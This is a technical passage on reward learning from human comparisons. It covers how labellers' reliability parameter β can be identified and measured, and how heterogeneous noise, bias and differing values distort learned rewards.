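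Some normalisations do add information, because they tie the reward to quantities that a program can measure. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) learn how one person trades off several scores that a program computes for each output, such as measures of a radiology summary's quality. They assume that the person's reward is a weighted average of the scores, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Doubling the weights would make them sum to two, so the person's choices can determine β as well as the weights. Requiring non-negative weights also rules out the reversed reward. The value of β depends on the units of the chosen scores, and it is meaningful only if the person judges by such an average.

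Anchor comparisons measure β directly, since β is the logit divided by the known gap. Payments can provide known gaps. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) studies a planner who asks people to choose between allocations, each with a payment. A person's logit is β × (difference in payment − difference in personal cost). The planner first learns the costs multiplied by β, then varies the payments to estimate β.

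For example, someone might choose option A over option B 62.2% of the time when both pay the same, and 92.4% of the time when A pays two dollars more. The extra two dollars raise the logit from 0.5 to 2.5, so β is 1 per dollar, and the person's preference for A when both pay the same is worth 50 cents. Comparing two people's β assumes that a dollar is worth the same to both. The method is also hard to apply to people who label language model answers, because they judge the quality of an answer and do not receive the option they choose.

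The scale of β is easier to fix in perceptual tasks because the experimenter sets the gap between the options. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Individual participants' slopes, which estimate β itself and not just ratios, ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. When the bars differed by one step, the least reliable participant would therefore be right about 61% of the time and the most reliable about 94%. So β can differ sixfold between people on a simple visual task, though the spread may be quite different for judgements of language models' answers.

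### How many anchor comparisons it takes

An anchor comparison should be neither too hard nor too easy. If the two items are equally good, every labeller splits evenly whatever their β. If one item is far better, nearly everyone gets it right. Fisher information makes the trade-off exact. A comparison with known gap d and probability p = σ(β·d) of a correct answer carries information

d²·p(1 − p)

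about β. The first factor grows with the gap, while p(1 − p) shrinks as the answer becomes more predictable.

An error of 0.1 matters much more for a β of 0.2 than for a β of 4, so it is better to work with the error as a fraction of β. Writing x for β·d, the information on this relative scale is x²·p(1 − p). Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

2/x = tanh(x/2),

which holds at x ≈ 2.40. The most informative comparisons are therefore those that the labeller answers correctly about 92% of the time. Each carries 0.439 units of information, so 100 of them give a relative standard error of 1/√43.9, or about 15%.

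| β·d | Correct answers | Relative standard error from 100 comparisons | Comparisons needed for 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 41% | 760 |
| 1 | 73% | 23% | 230 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 15% | 100 |
| 4 | 98% | 19% | 160 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 34% | 500 |

Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, so an error of 7.5% needs about 400 comparisons at the best gap. The best gap depends on the β being measured, so it is better to use anchors with a range of gaps. The last row is only a rough guide, because at that level a labeller makes about one mistake in 400 comparisons. A hundred comparisons will usually contain no mistakes, and the maximum-likelihood estimate of β is then infinite.

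Anchor comparisons differ from the comparisons that are best for learning rewards. For a labeller with a known β, the information about the gap is β²·p(1 − p), which is greatest when the two items are equally good. A dataset of pairs of nearly equal items can therefore be efficient for learning the reward while containing almost no information about which labellers are reliable.

Estimating the ratio of two labellers' βs is harder than estimating one β, because both estimates contribute error. Suppose labeller 1 has twice the β of labeller 2, and each judges the same pair 100 times. If labeller 1 is right 92% of the time, labeller 2 will be right about 77% of the time, and the relative standard error of the ratio will be about 25%. A 95% interval around an estimated ratio of 2 would run from about 1.2 to 3.3, which is enough to tell which labeller is more reliable but not by how much. The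 reward gap between the two items doesn't need to be known, because it cancels in the ratio.

All these figures assume that the slope model is correct. If the labeller sometimes lapses, the model underestimates β, and adding more anchors does not remove the error. For a labeller with β = 1 and a lapse rate of 10%, the estimate of β from anchors with a gap of 2.4 settles at 0.81.

### When β varies from pair to pair

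So far each labeller has had the same β for every pair. Xing argues that this is unrealistic because some differences are harder to notice than others. A glaring mistake and a subtle one may make an answer equally bad, but labellers will catch the glaring one more often. So when labellers split evenly between two responses, the responses may be equally good, or one may be much worse in a way that few people notice.

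If β can take any positive value for each pair, the sizes of the rewards are no longer identifiable. Labeller 1 above has logits of 2 for A over B, 1 for B over C and, by addition, 3 for A over C. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 give these logits with β = 1 for every pair. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 also give them, with a β of 2 for the first pair, 1/9 for the second and 0.3 for the third. Xing proves that any rewards in the right order fit, because β can be set to the logit divided by the difference between the two proposed rewards. If labellers may also favour an item for reasons unrelated to its reward, such as its format, any rewards fit, in any order.

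If some pairs are harder to judge than others, but to the same degree for every labeller, comparisons can still reveal the ratios between labellers' reliabilities. A labeller's slope on a pair is then the labeller's own β times a factor for the pair. The table of logits still has rank one, and dividing one labeller's row by another's still gives the ratio of their β. Dividing entries within a row no longer gives the ratio of the reward gaps, because each gap is multiplied by its pair's difficulty factor. One can therefore know that one labeller is twice as reliable as another without knowing the size of any reward gap.

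Comparisons from even one labeller can partly test whether β is constant. With a constant β, the logits for A over B and B over C must add up to the logit for A over C. More generally, the logits around any closed cycle of comparisons must sum to zero. If the slope model is otherwise right, a nonzero sum rules out a constant β. However, a zero sum does not prove that β is constant, as the rewards of 10, 9 and 0 show.

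Xing uses a failure of this test to construct a case in which every majority is right but the learned ranking is wrong. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Labellers prefer A to B and A to C by only 60% to 40%, because A's advantages are hard to see, while they prefer B to C by 88% to 12%. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair gives rewards of about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. The fit puts B first because B's large margin over C raises its reward more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

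Real data show some sign of such inconsistencies. Xing examined 15,001 votes on 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare models' answers. Giving each model a single score left 4.2% of the logits' total squared size unexplained, compared with 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). This is weak evidence for pair-specific β, because the votes come from many people and many prompts, which could produce cycles without any change in attention. The result was also no longer significant at the 5% level when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side (p = 0.06). The practical effect was small, at 0.0034 bits per comparison.

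Measurements other than the choices, such as response times, might help distinguish a small gap from a low β. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Response times carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, whereas a single choice carried 0.0001. But the gap was always visible, so a slow answer usually meant a close pair. The experiment does not show how long people take when they fail to notice a serious flaw in one response.

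### When the form of the errors is unknown

The arguments above all rely on some model of how people err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer about a person's reward from their behaviour without such a model. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so that a shortage of data does not limit the inference.

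Even this observer cannot rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that ignores it and produces exactly the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, but the result has a serious consequence. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they show that whatever policy a system follows, there is some possible reward under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

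The obvious reply is that such a planner is contrived and that one should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. They then give three explanations that are simple but useless:

- The person has no preferences at all and just happens to behave this way.
- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward for doing whatever they in fact do.
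- The person is perfectly irrational, always picks the action with the lowest reward, and is penalised for whatever they in fact do.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. These three contain little else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A preference for simplicity also does not determine the sign of the reward, because reversing any planner and its reward together takes only a few extra symbols and leaves the behaviour unchanged. This is the same ambiguity as between (β, r) and (−β, −r), but it holds for every model of human error.

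The argument from simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure a program's length. The results hold only for languages in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward, take little code, and nobody has settled which languages count as reasonable. The claim that the true explanation is much more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments about how intricate human biases are. Their framework also allows the reward to depend on the situation as well as the action, whereas in reward modelling a response usually has the same reward whatever it is compared with. Under that restriction, a labeller whose choices form a cycle cannot be perfectly rational, but the comparisons can still be explained equally well by reversing every reward and assuming that the labeller prefers lower rewards.

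This is consistent with the result about ratios. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learning a reward requires "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about people's rewards or planners that behaviour alone cannot establish. The slope model is one such assumption, because it reduces each labeller's planner to a single number. The shared reward and the honest majority are others. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions will be enough to infer the rest from data, and they point out that people do something similar. People often agree about when somebody else is acting irrationally, which suggests that they share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. But these judgements are not universal. In one study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

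## Telling unreliability from bias and from different values

If a labeller keeps disagreeing with the shared reward, a slope model can account for it only by lowering that labeller's β. The disagreement can have at least three causes. The labeller may make random errors, and so might answer differently if shown the same comparison again. They may have a systematic bias, where a factor that should not matter, such as an item's position on the screen, its length or the wording of the question, pushes their choices in the same direction every time. Or they may be carefully applying a different reward.

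Unreliability, bias and different values need different remedies. More labels average out random errors, but they don't remove a bias that many labellers share. A labeller with different values isn't making an error, and how to handle the disagreement depends on whose preferences the system is supposed to follow.

### A careful labeller with a β of zero

Suppose nine labellers judge answers by accuracy and a tenth judges by brevity. All ten follow the Bradley-Terry model for their own reward, so the tenth is as careful as the others. Suppose also that the two answers in every pair differ by 2 in both accuracy and brevity. The tenth labeller then picks the more accurate answer 88% of the time when it is the shorter one and 12% of the time when it is the longer one.

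Now fix the reward at what the other nine labellers' choices imply, and estimate the tenth labeller's β. Because all the gaps are equal, the estimate is the logit of the share of accurate answers chosen, divided by 2:

| Pairs in which the accurate answer is the longer one | Accurate answers chosen | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 1 |
| 25% | 69% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 75% | 31% | −0.40 |
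| 100% | 12% | −1 |

The tenth labeller is the same in every row, and only the mix of pairs changes. An estimate of 0 removes their choices from the fit. A negative estimate reverses their choices, so even when they agree with everyone else that a short, accurate answer is better, the fit counts that choice against the answer.

The rank-one test would detect the problem, because the tenth labeller's logits are not a multiple of the others', but it would not identify the cause.

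### Asking the same person again

Repeated comparisons are more direct, because they compare a labeller's choices with that labeller's own earlier ones. Someone who picks one of two answers with probability p makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)², provided they don't remember their first choice. This is 79% for the tenth labeller and 50% for someone choosing at random. In 20 repeated pairs, the tenth labeller would match at least 15 of their earlier choices about 77% of the time, and someone choosing at random would do so about 2% of the time.

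Swapping the two items' positions for the second showing exposes position bias as well. If positions are random and the accurate answer is the longer one in half of the pairs, all three of these labellers get an estimated β of 0:

| Labeller | Same answer twice, same positions | Same answer twice, positions swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the left item | 100% | 0% |
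| Carefully prefers the shorter answer | 79% | 79% |

Matching answers to repeated pairs rule out random error but not every bias. A labeller who always prefers the longer response will choose it in either position, every time. Whether this preference is a bias or a value depends on whether length ought to count, and collecting more choices cannot settle that. A low rate of matching answers is also ambiguous, because a careful labeller who finds two responses equally good will give matching answers only half the time. The repeated pairs should therefore include some on which almost anyone would have a preference.

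### FactorBT

When the source of a bias is known, a model can estimate the bias instead of discarding the labeller. Crowd-BT learns nothing from people who answer by position. Bugakova and colleagues proposed FactorBT, in which labeller j judges the items with probability wⱼ and otherwise reacts to irrelevant features of the task:

P(first chosen) = wⱼ·σ(d) + (1 − wⱼ)·σ(bⱼ·z).

Here z describes the irrelevant features. If position is the only such feature, z is +1 when the first item is on the left and −1 when it is on the right. The parameter bⱼ gives the strength and direction of the labeller's reaction to them. With several features, the labeller has a separate reaction to each, and each reaction is multiplied by its feature's value before the products are added up. If bⱼ = 0, the last factor is one half and the formula becomes the lapse model with a lapse rate of 1 − wⱼ.

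A labeller with w = 0.6 who picks the left item whenever they are not judging will pick the left of two equally good items 70% of the time. In such pairs, all of their choices of the right item come from real judgements, but only 43% (0.3/0.7) of their choices of the left item do. FactorBT therefore gives more weight to this person's right-hand choices. If the positions were random, Crowd-BT would fit the same labeller with q = 0.8 and give choices on both sides equal weight.

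Bugakova and colleagues estimate the rewards, w and b together by maximum likelihood. In a simulation with two irrelevant features and about 40 comparisons per worker, the estimated rewards had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. For the workers' reactions to the features, the correlation was only about 0.5, so individual biases are hard to measure with this much data.

Bugakova and colleagues also used 13,856 judgements by 624 workers about which of two passages was harder to read, and added simulated workers who always answered "passage A". Only FactorBT's accuracy stayed stable as the number of simulated workers rose to equal the number of real ones. FactorBT was also the most accurate method before any were added, which suggests that the real workers had some position bias. The results were less clear when workers compared pages of search results from Google and Yandex. Here the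 simulated spammers were of two kinds, with some always choosing the left page and others always choosing Yandex. FactorBT still identified the better search engine, but Crowd-BT was steadier, which they leave for further study.

FactorBT corrects only for features that someone has listed as irrelevant. If the list includes length, the model will treat a considered preference for thorough answers as a bias.

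### Taste and scale

Economists have long argued about a similar problem in studies of consumers and travellers. They call the weights that a person gives to an option's features taste, and they call β scale. They can estimate only the product of β and each weight from people's choices. If these products are proportional across two groups, the groups may have the same taste and differ only in scale. But if one group's products for accuracy and brevity are 4 and 2 and the other's are 2 and 4, a difference in scale alone cannot explain the gap.

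Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter in the Estimation and Comparison of Multinomial Logit Models*, proposed a two-step test to separate differences in taste from differences in scale between two datasets. The analyst first fits each dataset separately, then fits them jointly with a common taste and a free ratio of scales. If the joint fit is not significantly worse, the analyst keeps the common taste and tests whether the scales are equal.

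*Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* (Hess and Rose, 2012) objected to a more ambitious use of the idea. Researchers had begun fitting models in which both taste and scale varied randomly from person to person, and reporting how much of the variation was due to scale. Hess and Rose accepted that people differ in scale but argued that these models cannot separate those differences from differences in taste. Because of the scale ambiguity, a varying β is equivalent to weights that rise and fall together. In their view, such models fit better because they allow more flexible distributions of weights, so the better fit is not evidence of differences in scale.

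The two positions are compatible. If the products are not proportional, something other than β differs between the groups. If they are proportional, the difference could be noise, or one group could care less about everything. Repeating comparisons doesn't distinguish these explanations, since people who care less also give the same answer less consistently.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which concerns language models, fits a scale but does not assume that the scale measures annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from an underspecified task or legitimate differences in preference. It also finds that variation in response length can change the fitted scale even when the strength of the preferences stays the same.

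### What anonymous choices hide

Telling unreliability from different values is harder when nobody records who made each choice, or when each person makes only one. Consider three populations of labellers who compare responses A, B and C in pairs. In the first, half the people rank them A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. In the second, all six possible rankings are equally common. Nobody in these two populations ever makes a mistake, while everyone in the third chooses at random. In all three, each response in a pair is expected to be chosen half the time, so the choices alone can't show whether the labellers are unreliable or have different values.

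| Population | Choose A over B | Same answer when asked again | Choose B over C, among those who chose A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposite rankings | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| All six rankings | 50% | 100% | 33% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In all three populations, choices split evenly on every pair, so collecting one choice per person cannot distinguish firm disagreement from pure noise, however many people are asked. Repeating a question to the same person identifies the population that answers at random, and asking that person about another pair distinguishes the other two.

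Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state that if labellers have different preferences and give only pairwise choices, finite data do not identify the distribution of those preferences, and that identification requires rankings of three or more responses. They credit this result to "Qin et al.", but the paper they cite is by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, as the reference list of *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) shows. Learning about individuals from pairwise choices may still be possible, because a ranking of three responses amounts to three comparisons known to come from the same person, and a labeller who judges enough pairs under one identity provides the same kind of link. The result matters most for datasets with few choices per person or no record of who made them.

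Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example in which a third of users strongly prefer long summaries, a third strongly prefer short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. The medium summary wins 50.3% of comparisons against either alternative, so a pooled fit ranks it first, although long and short summaries both have a higher average reward. Two thirds of the users have strong preferences, but the near-even split makes their choices look like noise. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous comparisons cannot reveal the average reward across such groups, but an approximate correction to DPO is possible if each comparison comes with another by the same user.

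Pooling labellers' choices can also produce contradictions that no individual holds. Suppose a third of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this example to show that sometimes no reward fits the pooled choices. The logits add up to 3·log 2 around the cycle instead of zero. Pooled data can therefore fail Xing's test for a constant β because labellers value different things, even if each labeller's β is constant.

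### Answers with no preference behind them

The discussion so far has assumed that each labeller has some reward, whether or not they follow it well. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference at all. They draw on survey research going back to Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

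Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, and from artefacts of the task, such as answers given without reading the response. They accept that a person who picks A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, which a noise model can represent. They object that a single noise parameter treats this person the same as someone who has no view or whose answers depend on how the question is worded.

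There are four proposed measures of a labeller's consistency. Temporal consistency is the share of repeated items that get the same answer both times, so a value near 0.5 for a two-way choice suggests guessing. Framing consistency is the share of questions that get the same answer when only the wording changes, and order consistency is the share of pairs for which the labeller picks the same option in both orders. Cross-item consistency is the correlation between answers to different items that involve the same value. None of these measures detects labellers who understand the task differently. If one labeller takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can be perfectly consistent.

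The evidence comes from ratings on scales of up to 100 points, not from comparisons. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which a person's ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. This classification depends heavily on their view of which content could support a preference, and the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are overall. Inconsistent ratings also don't necessarily mean inconsistent comparisons, because someone can use a scale erratically and still always know which of two answers they prefer.

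A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains people's ratings of how harmful prompts are, including three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent in meaning. In 16.7% of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

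### The filtering experiment

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether removing inconsistent annotators would change the collective verdict on which prompts are harmful. PluriHarms has no repeated items, so they used a different measure:

1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and the researchers kept only the labels on which all three agreed.
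2. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, they computed the variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme.
3. They divided this by the variance expected from the same number of prompts drawn at random from that annotator's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that the ratings vary as much within the theme as they do in general.
4. They split the annotators at the median ratio and repeatedly drew panels of five from everyone, from the more consistent half and from the less consistent half. A prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50.

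The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and their average harm rating was −0.65. Using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but its detailed account gives only these two counts and does not show how the percentage was calculated. The abstract also describes the 13-point difference between the halves as the effect of filtering, but removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by about half as much, or 6.6 points.

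More seriously, the ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves. Someone who rates mild prompts at 10 and severe ones at 90 in every theme would have a ratio of about 1, because their ratings vary as much within themes as across them. Ghafouri and colleagues take such a ratio as a sign of weak or absent preferences, yet this person might give exactly the same ratings next month. The experiment shows that selecting annotators by this ratio changes the verdicts, but not whether the selection removed noise or people with a more lenient or more discriminating standard.

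### Whether to down-weight inconsistent labellers

The case for down-weighting labellers is strongest when they contradict themselves on easy, repeated comparisons. Their choices then contain almost no information about any reward, so ignoring them does not exclude a point of view. The gain can be large in small panels. Suppose three careful labellers each pick the better response 88% of the time and two others guess. A majority vote is right about 90% of the time with all five labellers and about 96% of the time with only the three careful ones. Collecting more labels from the same mix of people would also help, but it would cost more.

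The argument against weighting labellers by estimated reliability is that weights based on agreement with the pooled reward penalise unusual values, such as a preference for brevity, as well as errors. Giving a minority less weight also moves the learned reward further from what they prefer, which can lower their estimated β again. Weights based on self-consistency avoid this but favour people who follow simple rules. Someone who always picks the longer answer will be more consistent than someone who weighs accuracy against tone and sometimes changes their mind.

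Inconsistency may also depend more on the question than on the labeller. When Ghafouri and colleagues modelled their ratio in PluriHarms, the variance between themes was 0.036 and the variance between annotators was only 0.008. Demographic and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation. This weakens the case for removing labellers entirely and favours weights that depend on both the labeller and the kind of item, although the ratio's faults limit this evidence too. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

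A labeller's consistency on repeated items is the safer basis for down-weighting their labels, and it is fairly cheap to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per labeller, each separated from the original by at least 20 other items. In their example of a project with 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each, repeating 5% of them adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

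## What happens when one noise level is assumed for everyone

Most reward models use the same β for every labeller instead of estimating each one's reliability. This is sensible when there is only one labeller or when the labellers are about equally reliable. When reliability varies widely, the learned reward can understate large differences between responses or even rank the responses in the wrong order.

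### When one β is enough

With a single labeller, a wrong β only rescales the learned reward. If the true β is 2 and we fit the reward model with β = 1, every reward doubles. Doubling the KL weight λ cancels the error exactly, and developers have to choose λ anyway.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study programs that infer a reward from a person's behaviour in a task rather than from comparisons. They ask whether a program that assumes a wrong parameter value would still rank all policies correctly, given unlimited data. No error in β, however large, changes the ranking, as they first proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). But even a tiny error in how heavily the person discounts future rewards can lead to a reward almost unrelated to the true one. β is therefore one of the safer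 parameters to guess, but the theorem concerns one person with one β. If labellers differ in β, their pooled choices do not follow the slope model for any β.

Assuming a shared β also avoids having to estimate one for each labeller, which is useful when each gives few answers. Even at the most informative reward gap, ten anchor comparisons determine a labeller's β only to within about 48%. If labellers' true β values typically differ from the average by 20%, the average is a better guess than an individual estimate until each person has answered about 57 anchor comparisons. It would take more ordinary comparisons than that, because their reward gaps are unknown.

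Even a lot of noise can do little harm if its level is the same throughout. In an experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend the paper's theory predicts still appeared, though the fit was slightly looser, perhaps because averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. The experiment did not include labellers with different noise levels.

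### Compression

Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring differences between labellers can bias the reward. This can happen even if everyone judges the same pairs. Suppose half the labellers have β = 2 and the other half answer at random:

| True gap | Careful half choose the better item | Random half | All labellers | Pooled logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1% | 50% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 50% | 74.1% | 1.05 |
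| 4 | 99.97% | 50% | 75.0% | 1.10 |

However large the reward gap, the better item never gets more than 75% of the choices, so the pooled logit cannot exceed log 3, or about 1.10. A gap of 4 looks only 1.4 times as large as a gap of 1. The distortion is milder when the pairs share items. If labellers compare three items with rewards of 0, 1 and 4 equally often, the Bradley-Terry model has to fit all three pairs with one set of rewards, and it estimates them as 0, 0.57 and 1.40. The gap of 4 then looks about 2.5 times as large as the gap of 1, still well below the true ratio of 4.

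Changing λ does not undo compression. With λ = 1 and the true rewards, training would multiply the odds of the better response by 2.7 for a gap of 1 and by 55 for a gap of 4. With the pooled logits from the table, the factors are 2.2 and 3.0. Lowering λ to 0.27 restores the factor of 55 but raises the factor for a gap of 1 to 19, so training would favour minor improvements too strongly.

Compression can also change which policy looks better overall, even though every pair is in the right order. Suppose one policy improves two answers by 1 each and another improves a single answer by 4. The second has the larger total improvement, 4 compared with 2, but under the pooled reward the first looks better, with 1.60 compared with 1.10.

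A lapse term can correct the ratio of gaps without any record of who labelled what. The pooled choices are exactly those of one person who has β = 2 and answers half the comparisons at random, so a fit with a lapse rate of 50% recovers the right ratio. But estimating a gap of about 1 to the same precision takes roughly four times as many comparisons as it would if we knew which half of the labellers to ignore. A model with a separate noise level for each labeller, such as that of Jin and colleagues, tries to get by with fewer comparisons by learning whom to ignore.

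### Reversal

If every β is positive and the same mix of labellers judges every pair equally often, the pooled fit still ranks the items correctly. When different people judge different pairs, it may not. Let A have a reward of 1, B a reward of 2 and C a reward of 0:

| Comparison | True gap | Labeller's β | Choices of the better item | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with C | 1 | 2 | 88.1% | 2 |
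| B with C | 2 | 0.5 | 73.1% | 1 |

With C at zero, the pooled fit gives A a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. It ranks A above B because a careful person judged A and a careless one judged B. More choices from the same labellers on the same pairs only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

Random assignment prevents the reversal. If each labeller makes half the choices on each pair, the pooled rewards are 1.11 for A and 1.79 for B. The order is right, but B's reward is only 1.6 times A's when it should be twice A's.

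In language-model data, assuming one noise level can reverse the ranking of features as well as of individual responses. If a careful labeller mostly sees pairs that differ in tone and a careless one mostly sees pairs that differ in accuracy, the pooled fit will give tone too much weight. This could happen in a project that sends everyday conversations to one group of labellers and technical questions to another.

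Allowing a separate β for each labeller does not by itself solve the problem, because the two labellers in the example have no pair in common. If the second labeller also compared A with C and chose A 62.2% of the time, it would be possible to infer that the first labeller's β is four times the second's. The fitted rewards would then correctly place B twice as far above C as A is.

### Measuring what a wrong β costs

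Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues tested how much a wrong β matters when a program learns from one person (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022; published at AAAI 2023). In the main experiments, a marker moves across a ten-by-ten grid of coloured tiles, and the reward assigns a value to each of four colours. The squares of the four values always sum to one, so the program cannot make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward.

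The procedure has three steps:

1. The person gives feedback according to a known reward, five times for each of four rewards. The program chooses the β that makes these 20 answers most probable.
2. The person gives five more answers, this time according to a reward that the program does not know. The program uses the estimated β to update a belief over 1,000 candidate rewards.
3. The program plans the best route for the average reward under its belief. Its regret is 0 if this route earns as much as the best possible one, and 1 if it earns no more than random movement.

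Ghosal and colleagues compared this fitted β with a default of β = 1 and with an oracle that used the true value. They tested comparisons, demonstrations of a route, and emergency stops, where the person halts the marker partway. For simulated people who followed the slope model, the fitted β did about as well as the oracle on all three, with an average error of about 0.05 to 0.06. The default did much worse when people were very noisy, but hardly worse when they were more reliable than β = 1 implies.

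Real people also have systematic biases. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with such biases and found that ignoring the biases and assuming β = 10 harmed inference far more than the biases did when the program modelled them. They did not separate the effect of ignoring the bias from the effect of assuming such a high β. Ghosal and colleagues later tested whether fitting β could compensate for a bias that the program left out of its model.

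The simulations included myopic people, who neglect later rewards; people who pay too much attention to the most intense moment; and optimists, who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. When these people gave demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism. The β that best described an optimist varied from one reward to another, so a β fitted to known rewards did not suit the unknown one. For demonstrators with both of the first two biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β and 0.05 for a program given the biases. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the advantage over the default is suggestive, and the last two figures are indistinguishable. Fitting β also helped with comparisons by myopic people, but did little for emergency stops.

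### The user study

Ghosal and colleagues then recruited seven people, who each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards. In each of 35 trials, they estimated one person's β from four of the rewards and then tried to infer the fifth.

The demonstrations were deliberately difficult. Participants steered with arrow keys at six steps per second, and the marker kept sliding if they did not press a key in time. Comparisons were easy, with unlimited time and a count of the steps that each route spent on each colour. These are the p-values for the difference between fitted and default β:

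| Feedback | p-value |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Program chooses between the two | 0.0001 |

Fitting β gave better results with demonstrations, and the improvement was especially large when the program could choose which kind of feedback to request. Comparisons showed no significant difference, which Ghosal and colleagues attribute to participants answering almost perfectly. The 35 trials came from only seven people, so a test that treats the trials as independent gives p-values that are too small.

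The study therefore supports fitting β when one kind of feedback is much noisier than another, but offers little evidence for fitting it with comparisons alone. It did not test pooling feedback across people, because the program learned from each person separately. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to calibrate on known rewards for simplicity rather than practicality.

### Why overestimating β does more harm

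Ghosal and colleagues advise underestimating β when no good estimate is available, and they support this advice with three propositions.

According to Proposition 1, if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest possible likelihood whatever β the program assumes, so underestimating β would do no harm. The proof is not sound in general. It uses the fact that the chosen item is better under the true reward, but another reward may make that item better by a wider margin. Suppose the true reward is 0.6 times accuracy plus 0.8 times brevity, and two responses differ only in accuracy, by 1. The true reward gives a gap of 0.6, but a reward that counts only accuracy gives a gap of 1, which makes the correct choice more likely for every positive β.

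The true reward always gives a perfect labeller's choices a probability of at least one half, so assuming a low β never makes the true reward look implausible. Suppose the reward is also a weighted sum of features, with a weight vector of fixed length, and the differences between items are spread evenly over all directions in feature space. Then, with enough data from a perfect labeller, the program will learn the correct reward whatever positive β it assumes.

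According to Proposition 2, the program concentrates its belief on fewer rewards as the assumed β rises. With β = 0, it learns nothing from a choice. Suppose a program is told that the gap between two items is 1, and it initially gives each item a 50% chance of being the better one. A person with a true β of 0.5 picks the better item 62% of the time. After seeing that person's choice, a program that assumes β = 0.5 assigns a 62% probability to the chosen item being better, while one that assumes β = 4 assigns 98%.

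If the person mistakenly picks an item that is worse by d, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β·d) (Proposition 3), so it shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. When d = 2, the likelihood is 0.12 with β = 1 but 0.0003 with β = 4. A program that assumes β = 4 may practically rule out the true reward after a single mistake of this size.

The average loss on a comparison shows how these effects balance. For a labeller with a true β of 1, the table gives the extra loss from assuming a β four times too high or four times too low, when the program uses the true gap:

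| Gap | Correct choices | Extra loss with β = 4 | Extra loss with β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.59 | 0.17 |
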